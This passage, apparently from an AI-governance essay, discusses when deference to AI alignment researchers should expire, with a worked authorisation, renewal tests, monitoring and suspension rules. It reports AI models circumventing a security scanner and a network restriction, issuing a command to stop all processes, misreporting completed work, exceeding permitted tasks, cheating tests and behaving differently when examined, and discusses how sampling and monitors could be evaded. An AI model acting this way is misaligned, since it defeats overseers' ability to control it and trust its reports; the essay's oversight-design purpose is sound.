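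Earlier models may have stopped at the barrier only because they could not get past it. If so, their good behaviour was weak evidence of how a more persistent successor would behave. Suspending a model also does not undo research it has already released. OpenAI quickly withdrew the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

In another case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was supposed to solve. When a security scanner blocked it, the model worked around the scanner and openly told the user it was doing so. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a safeguard that approved or blocked one action at a time was the wrong kind of check.

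OpenAI suspended access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember instructions for longer, and built a monitor that tracks the whole session and can pause it. If the alarm was false, the user can let the model continue. Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and the company judged the ones they missed to be minor.

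That judgment is debatable. In one of the "minor" cases, the model issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop, and the command failed only because it timed out. OpenAI did not publish a detection rate or the number of replays. It also replayed situations it already knew about, which resembles retesting a pilot on the manoeuvre they have just failed. However, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access, and ordinary use is a broader test than the replays.

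A captain who passes a recheck regains her full authority, but the model returned only to limited, monitored use. That seems more sensible when the developer doesn't know whether retraining removed the cause of a fault. OpenAI already faces some pressure to relax the monitor. It made the first version deliberately cautious and has since been adjusting it to interrupt staff less often.

### When the alarm goes off

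A later incident showed that much depends on what a company does after a monitor raises an alarm. On 20 September 2026, a different OpenAI research model got around a network restriction during training and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted the company after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours after the alert. An AI system working at 50 times human speed, as in Redwood Research's example, could do about three working weeks of human work in that time.

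OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after the incident, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's later safety statement. The company also built a central control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This shortens the delay after someone decides to act, but the decision may still take hours.

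OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains its frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools. A model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before public release. These reviews take place when a model's role changes, so they would not catch a slow change within one stage, though continuous monitoring might.

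### The model that OpenAI did not release

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in some internal tests the model did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without asking for further instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" in both areas.

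Both faults matter a great deal for alignment research, because a researcher who can't repeat a month of an agent's work has to rely on the agent's account of which experiments it ran and which failed.

Mint reports that the new version was also less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. The long-running model had shown both the persistence and the risk. An update that makes a model more useful can therefore be a reason to test it again.

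The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the company did not name. The decision to scrap the launch shows that OpenAI's tests could stop a valuable product, but not how demanding those tests were.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested that previous version, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated cybersecurity exercises before its release. According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, the model carried out an unauthorised attack through simulated software suppliers in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's usual safeguards were off, and the institute noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Still, a developer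 that compares each version only with the one before could let standards slip a little at a time. A fixed standard would prevent that, as long as the test remained hard for newer models to recognise.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks after shelving 6.1. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes 6.2 as the company's most capable model for complex professional projects. But according to the safety report quoted by thezvi, 6.2 was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, a fault similar to one that had stopped the release of 6.1. OpenAI may have judged the remaining problem tolerable with stronger monitoring, but the public has no common scale for comparing the two decisions.

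Outside organisations may soon provide more evidence. In November OpenAI agreed to admit four independent organisations, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that one of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One claim they will examine is that models have not tried to subvert OpenAI's safeguards during internal use. Apollo plans to publish its conclusions, but OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence.

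## Proposals for renewing or withdrawing deference to AI alignment researchers

After OpenAI suspended its long-running model, the company had to decide what would justify reinstating it. A developer with an expiry rule would decide this before the AI started work, when nobody was waiting for its results yet. People who propose handing alignment research to AI systems have written a lot about when to start trusting them, but much less about when that trust should expire.

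### Trust that the AI has to maintain

Redwood Research thinks the first AI system to take over this research can be imperfectly aligned, as long as it is good enough to improve its own alignment and judgment, and then those of its successors, so that later deference goes better. It calls this a "Basin of Good Deference", in which AI systems would correct small flaws, though large ones could leave them outside the basin. Redwood Research is fairly confident that something like the basin exists but unsure how hard it is to get into. Given a good start, it tentatively puts the chance that the AI systems would manage the risks at more than 90 per cent, even with only about a month's lead over rivals.

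If AI systems do correct themselves like this, a developer will need expiry dates less over time. Otherwise, small faults will build up from one version to the next, and an early expiry date could limit the damage. Giving successive versions equally difficult checks would provide some evidence of which is happening.

Most of Redwood Research's advice on testing concerns the period before full deference. One idea is a long trial run, in which a developer that expects to defer to an AI for five months could first give it a month on a large but less dangerous project. The developer would then have to extrapolate from the trial to a period only five times as long. At 50 times human speed, each copy of the AI would do about four years of work in that month. Grading the work is the hard part, because people might need many months or years to check a conceptual project of that size.

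After full deference, Redwood Research would have the AI keep assessing how well deference is going and bring people back in if that seems better than the alternatives. But if the AI systems are better than people at this in the time available, and the developer cannot slow down, Redwood would prefer that the systems fix a problem rather than stop. That is reasonable as long as the AI's judgment is sound, but an AI whose judgment has gone wrong may also misjudge whether to stop, much as the private pilots misjudged which skills they had lost.

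Deference can also expire when the AI finishes a task, such as building and testing its successor, instead of on a set date. The developer needs good reason to think that the AI is at least as capable and trustworthy as the people it replaces, and will stay so until the task is complete. Comparing the AI with people is fair, since human researchers also make mistakes and cut corners. But the developer has only short tests as evidence about what may be years' worth of work.

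The AI systems could keep testing one another as the work gets harder, but this helps only if their faults differ. If the same bad argument persuades every copy, none of them will report it. When deference expires, an outside examiner checks the systems and may notice what they have all missed. However, Redwood Research guesses that most of the difficulty is in getting AI systems to safely match top human experts for a month or so, and that extending this to a decade is easier. If so, a long period between renewals is less risky than it looks.

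### Work that people can check

How long deference should last also depends on the kind of research. In a 2025 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful about automating research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, such as mathematical proof, than about automating what he calls conceptual research, which people evaluate mainly by thinking about it. An experiment can show whether a training method makes a small model lie less often, but whether that is any reason to trust a much larger model is a more conceptual question. Carlsmith would automate the checkable research first and use it to develop better ways of evaluating the rest.

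He also distinguishes between evaluating a piece of work and evaluating the process that produced it. A reader can judge a textbook on string theory by working through the equations or by finding out who wrote it. Researchers often have good evidence that a human colleague is honestly trying to do good work. Such evidence is harder to get for an AI, so an examiner has to rely more on the work itself.

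Carlsmith uses "hand-off" for the point at which people no longer play a meaningful role in ensuring the research is safe or good. Short of that, AI systems could work without waiting for approval while people evaluate the results as they come out and step in only if they find a problem. This avoids a bottleneck but leaves the burden of proof on the people looking for faults. An expiry date on this deference would return that burden to the developer.

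A commenter in the online discussion *Can we safely automate alignment research* objects that ordinary science depends on conceptual work too. The commenter had looked up how long certain neurotransmitters take to be reabsorbed and found very different figures. Anyone using these figures first has to work out what each experiment measured. An authorisation for "empirical research" would therefore cover many judgments that are hard to check. A developer would do better to list the decisions that the AI may make.

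Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute are more pessimistic about human checking. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), they argue that alignment research done by AI systems could lead a developer to conclude with confidence that a dangerous model is safe, even if those systems are not scheming. Some of the most important tasks have no clear standard of success, and human judgment about them is systematically flawed. An AI trained on that judgment will tend to make the mistakes that people don't notice.

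An AI researcher may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. One example is an AI researcher that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI systems also produce far more research than people do, so reviewers may have to rush.

A developer deciding whether its next model is safe must combine many results, which may share a weakness. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the next model schemes, and ten papers each report a reassuring result. Each paper was certain to do so if the model is safe, and had a 50 per cent chance of doing so if it schemes. If the papers are independent, the chance of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100. Now suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption and would have been reassuring whether or not the model schemes. The chance of scheming is then about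 1 in 41, a hundred times higher, even if every calculation in the papers is correct.

In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists gave up the luminiferous aether, the medium they thought light travelled through, after experiments failed to support it. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct theirs, because a developer could release a misaligned AI before anyone finds the error.

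Their argument is mostly about what training is likely to produce, and they don't measure how often reviewers miss an AI's errors compared with a person's. They do cite some worrying behaviour on impossible coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29 per cent of samples. These lies are easy to catch because the examiner knows the task is impossible, so a few such tasks would be useful in any renewal test.

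### Rules that already set a date or a trigger

AI companies have used both dates and triggers to decide when to test models for dangerous capabilities. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic committed to reassessing a model when its "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power, had grown fourfold, or when six months of fine-tuning and other improvements had accumulated. It used calendar time for these improvements because it could not precisely measure their effect. Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework aimed for a test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning. The different figures suggest that neither company had much evidence for its choice.

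These triggers are better for deciding when to recheck a model's capabilities than its behaviour. Betley and colleagues made GPT-4o broadly misaligned with a small amount of training on insecure code, which would hardly have changed its effective compute. A developer needs a much more sensitive trigger for rechecking whether an AI researcher is still trustworthy.

Under the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, an outside body's certificate for a high-risk AI system lasts at most four or five years, depending on the type of system. The body can extend it only after a reassessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the certificate has not expired, but the provider of a system that keeps learning in use can describe some changes in advance and have the first assessment cover them. The Act does not list alignment research as a high-risk use, and a four-year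 term would be far too long for a system that works at many times human speed.

The advance list of changes is still worth copying. A developer and its examiners could agree in advance on a few changes that need no new check, such as moving the same model to different hardware, and require a new check after any other change. Staff would then find it harder to argue that a change they had just made was too small to count.

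Illinois requires annual audits of AI developers from 2028. Auditors could find a badly run testing programme if they look mainly at how a company tests its models, as NRC inspectors look at a plant's requalification programme. But a model might enter and leave service between two audits.

### One authorisation, worked through

The following example of an authorisation uses invented numbers. A laboratory has an AI system that reads the plan, code, data and write-up of each alignment experiment and decides whether the results support the conclusion. If the AI approves, other researchers, human and AI, may build on the result without checking it again. The AI judges 200 experiments a week.

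| Part | Terms |
|---|---|
| Scope | Experiments on training methods for small models. People decide whether a model is safe to release and which questions to study |
| Term | Six weeks or 1,200 verdicts, whichever comes first |
| Change triggers | New parameters, instructions or tools, or a new kind of experiment, unless the change is on a list agreed in advance |
| Unseen test | 30 faulty experiments, of which the AI must reject at least 27, and 30 sound ones, of which it must approve at least 24 |
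| Graders | Three researchers who do not depend on the AI's verdicts, at least one from outside the company |
| Routine sample | 60 verdicts a term, chosen at random after the AI has given them |
| Suspension | A failed or overdue test, two serious errors in the sample, or one attempt to mislead a grader |
| Return | A new test with new experiments, then one term with a narrower scope |

The proposal covers verdicts that a later experiment could show to be wrong. The AI keeps no notes between experiments, because notes would change it a little every day and the test results would soon no longer apply to it.

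The examiners need experiments that the AI has not seen. They could plant a fault in a sound experiment, for instance by giving the retrained model easier questions than the original model. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using research that people completed after the model's training data ends. Redwood Research suggests using organisations' unpublished conceptual work. A few of the faulty experiments should lack the data needed to reach any conclusion, so that the right response is to say so. As in a first-look evaluation, the AI gets no practice on similar material.

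If the AI truly catches 95 per cent of faults of this kind, it will reach the pass mark of 27 out of 30 about 94 per cent of the time. If it catches only 80 per cent, it has about a 12 per cent chance of passing. The examiners could reduce that chance by using more faulty experiments, but these take a lot of work to prepare. With one test every six weeks, the laboratory needs 520 new experiments a year. If each takes an expert two days to prepare, that is full-time work for about five people.

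When the examiners planted the fault, the graders mainly have to decide whether the AI rejected the experiment for the right reason. They also grade human researchers' verdicts on the same experiments, without knowing which verdicts are the AI's, which keeps them from favouring either side. Including the human verdicts also shows the laboratory whether people would have passed. The outside grader matters because the company may not want an entirely candid AI. Redwood Research points out that an AI with good judgment might tell its developer that the company has been reckless, which would give the company a reason to train it to be less candid.

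The random sample covers ordinary work. If 5 per cent of the AI's verdicts are wrong, a sample of 60 will include at least one wrong verdict about 95 per cent of the time. If 1 per cent are wrong, it will include one only about 45 per cent of the time. Both figures assume that the reviewers recognise any error they see.

Suppose the AI passes on 1 March. In the third week, the laboratory wants to give it a tool for rerunning other people's code. The tool is not on the agreed list, so the examiners test the AI with it while a copy without it continues to judge experiments. An airline cannot do this because it cannot copy a captain. If the new configuration passes, it starts a new term; otherwise, the laboratory keeps using the AI without the tool.

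Suppose instead that the laboratory drops the idea, and in the fifth week the sample turns up two bad approvals. In both cases, the experimenters had run a method many times and reported only the best result. A manager who runs none of the affected projects suspends the AI the same day. The AI has given about 1,000 verdicts since it last passed the test, too many to redo. Staff search for other experiments with repeated runs, review those first, and mark anything built on them as provisional. They also look at verdicts from before 1 March, because the last test may have missed the same fault.

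The laboratory then trains several new versions. It is better to keep the two bad approvals out of training and use them to choose between versions, because versions trained on them might learn to reject only similar experiments. The more versions the laboratory tries, the more likely it is that one will do well on these two cases by luck, so the version it chooses must still pass a new test. The two errors stay on the record that examiners consult when they test later versions.

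### Recognising the test

An AI that knows when it is being examined could work carefully for the examiners and poorly the rest of the time, and models can already tell many tests from real use. The laboratory can make the tests harder to recognise by mixing the 60 test experiments into the ordinary weekly load. The routine sample is a better safeguard because reviewers draw it from verdicts the AI has already given in real work, so there is no test to recognise. Reviewers would soon detect an AI that was careless whenever it believed nobody was testing it.

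Sampling would probably miss an AI that deliberately misjudged one important experiment. If the laboratory samples 60 of 1,200 verdicts, it has a 5 per cent chance of picking the bad one. It could also review every verdict on which a lot of later work depends, which would be worth doing even with an honest AI. But a capable scheming AI might still hide the fault from the reviewers.

This objection is stronger for some developers than for others if Redwood Research is right about the sources of risk. On the path Redwood expects by default, somewhat more of the risk comes from AI systems that lack the alignment, wisdom or competence for the job than from schemers. It thinks scheming probably accounts for most of the remaining risk at a developer that works hard on safety and has months to spare. Renewal tests are better at detecting incompetence than scheming, so they would help most at a careless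 company, which is also the least likely to adopt them.

### Examiners who know less than the AI

Check pilots can fly the manoeuvres they grade, but people who examine an AI that does alignment research may eventually be worse at research than the AI, and may mark down good work because they don't understand it.

Still, examiners can set questions they couldn't answer unaided. For example, they can give the AI an experiment whose flaw came to light only after a year of follow-up work, and see whether it finds the flaw, even if none of them would have spotted it. They can also ask the AI to predict which results will hold up in larger models, then run some of those experiments and score the predictions. Redwood Research likes forecasting as a test because it is easy to score and draws on some of the judgment that strategic decisions require. The test would be less informative about that judgment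 if the developer had trained the AI to forecast.

Other experiments could show how far weak examiners can be trusted. Bowkis and colleagues propose giving non-experts questions that experts can already answer, and testing which review methods bring them closest to the right answers. Redwood Research proposes varying how closely people supervise an AI during training and measuring how its later work changes. If the work gets much worse as supervision weakens, the AI may have learned to satisfy its supervisors instead of doing good research, and the developer should expect trouble on problems that nobody can supervise well.

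These methods all require that someone eventually learns whether the judgment was right. They work for many judgments about experiments, but a developer may have to release a much more capable model to learn whether releasing it was safe.

### More work than anyone can check

If the laboratory grows from 200 experiments a week to 10,000, a term of 1,200 verdicts will last about 20 hours, and the examiners will need about 500 new test experiments every week. If the laboratory drops the limit on verdicts and keeps the six-week limit, the AI will give 60,000 verdicts on the basis of one passed test.

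A random sample of 60 verdicts gives almost as good an estimate of the error rate in 60,000 verdicts as in 1,200. But if 1 per cent of all verdicts are wrong, the laboratory will have 600 wrong verdicts instead of 12, and other AI systems will have built on some of them within hours.

The developer could let the AI keep working but restrict how its results are used. Researchers might use the AI's recent verdicts in small follow-up experiments, but not in training the developer's next flagship model until the AI has passed another check. People would then have to check the AI only before decisions that the developer could not easily reverse. This would slow the work somewhat, and a developer in a close race may be tempted to call every such decision urgent.

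### Withdrawing an AI that people depend on

A rule that suspends the AI is not very credible if the laboratory cannot operate without the AI. Managers will know this when they set the pass mark, and so will the graders. The FAA can threaten to withdraw an airline's Advanced Qualification Program because the airline can return to the traditional system. A laboratory likewise needs a way to keep working while its AI is suspended.

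One possible replacement is an earlier version of the AI that still has a valid pass, perhaps with a narrower scope. It would be quick to bring back, but it may have the same fault, especially if the two versions shared much of their training. Another is a group of people who can judge the 20 most important experiments each week while the rest wait. Unlike the AI, these people will lose skill if they don't practise, so it makes sense to require a minimum of recent experience from them. Reviewing the routine sample, at ten verdicts a week, would give them some of that experience.

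The laboratory could also practise working without the AI for two days each term, to find out which projects stop and whether anyone still understands them. Airlines don't need such a drill because their captains regularly go on leave.

These measures help little once AI systems do nearly all the research at many times human speed, because the people on standby might need months to understand what they were taking over. Redwood Research's preference for repair over halting is easier to defend in that situation, since halting may let a less careful rival take the lead. A developer that wants to be able to withdraw deference therefore has to prepare for it early and stop extending the AI's scope when the drills start to fail.

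### Dates, triggers, monitoring and refusal

The case for calendar expiry is that it works even if no one notices a problem or dares to raise one, and that it gives the examiners a regular budget. A fast AI also needs a limit on how much work it can do before renewal.

Checking only after changes avoids testing a stable system that would almost certainly pass. But someone has to report each change, and the person who knows about a new tool often wants to use it, so they may have a reason not to report it. A laboratory that logs every change automatically could set a longer fixed term than one that relies on its staff to report changes.

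Continuous monitoring is the fastest of these methods. A monitor could stop an AI on the same day it tampers with its scores, whereas the next renewal may be a month away. Monitoring works best on actions that a monitor can recognise as wrong. A verdict based on a subtle misunderstanding looks like any other, and a monitor built from the same model may share the misunderstanding.

Refusing to defer avoids all these difficulties but makes research much slower. The best reason to refuse comes from Bowkis and colleagues' argument. If people can't recognise the errors that matter, regular renewals might make a laboratory more confident without making it safer. Carlsmith sees great value in going more slowly but doubts that the world will manage a long pause. A company may also officially refuse to defer while deferring in practice. A reviewer who signs off 200 reports in an eight-hour day has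 less than two and a half minutes for each, and is deferring to the AI without any terms.

A laboratory can set different terms of deference for different decisions. For verdicts on small experiments, where errors tend to be discovered and do limited harm, it could reasonably defer for a fixed term, with change triggers and monitoring. It has much less reason to defer on whether its next model is safe to release, because it could not set a renewal test with known answers and might not be able to undo a mistake. If people make that decision, they will still need time to read more than the AI's summary.
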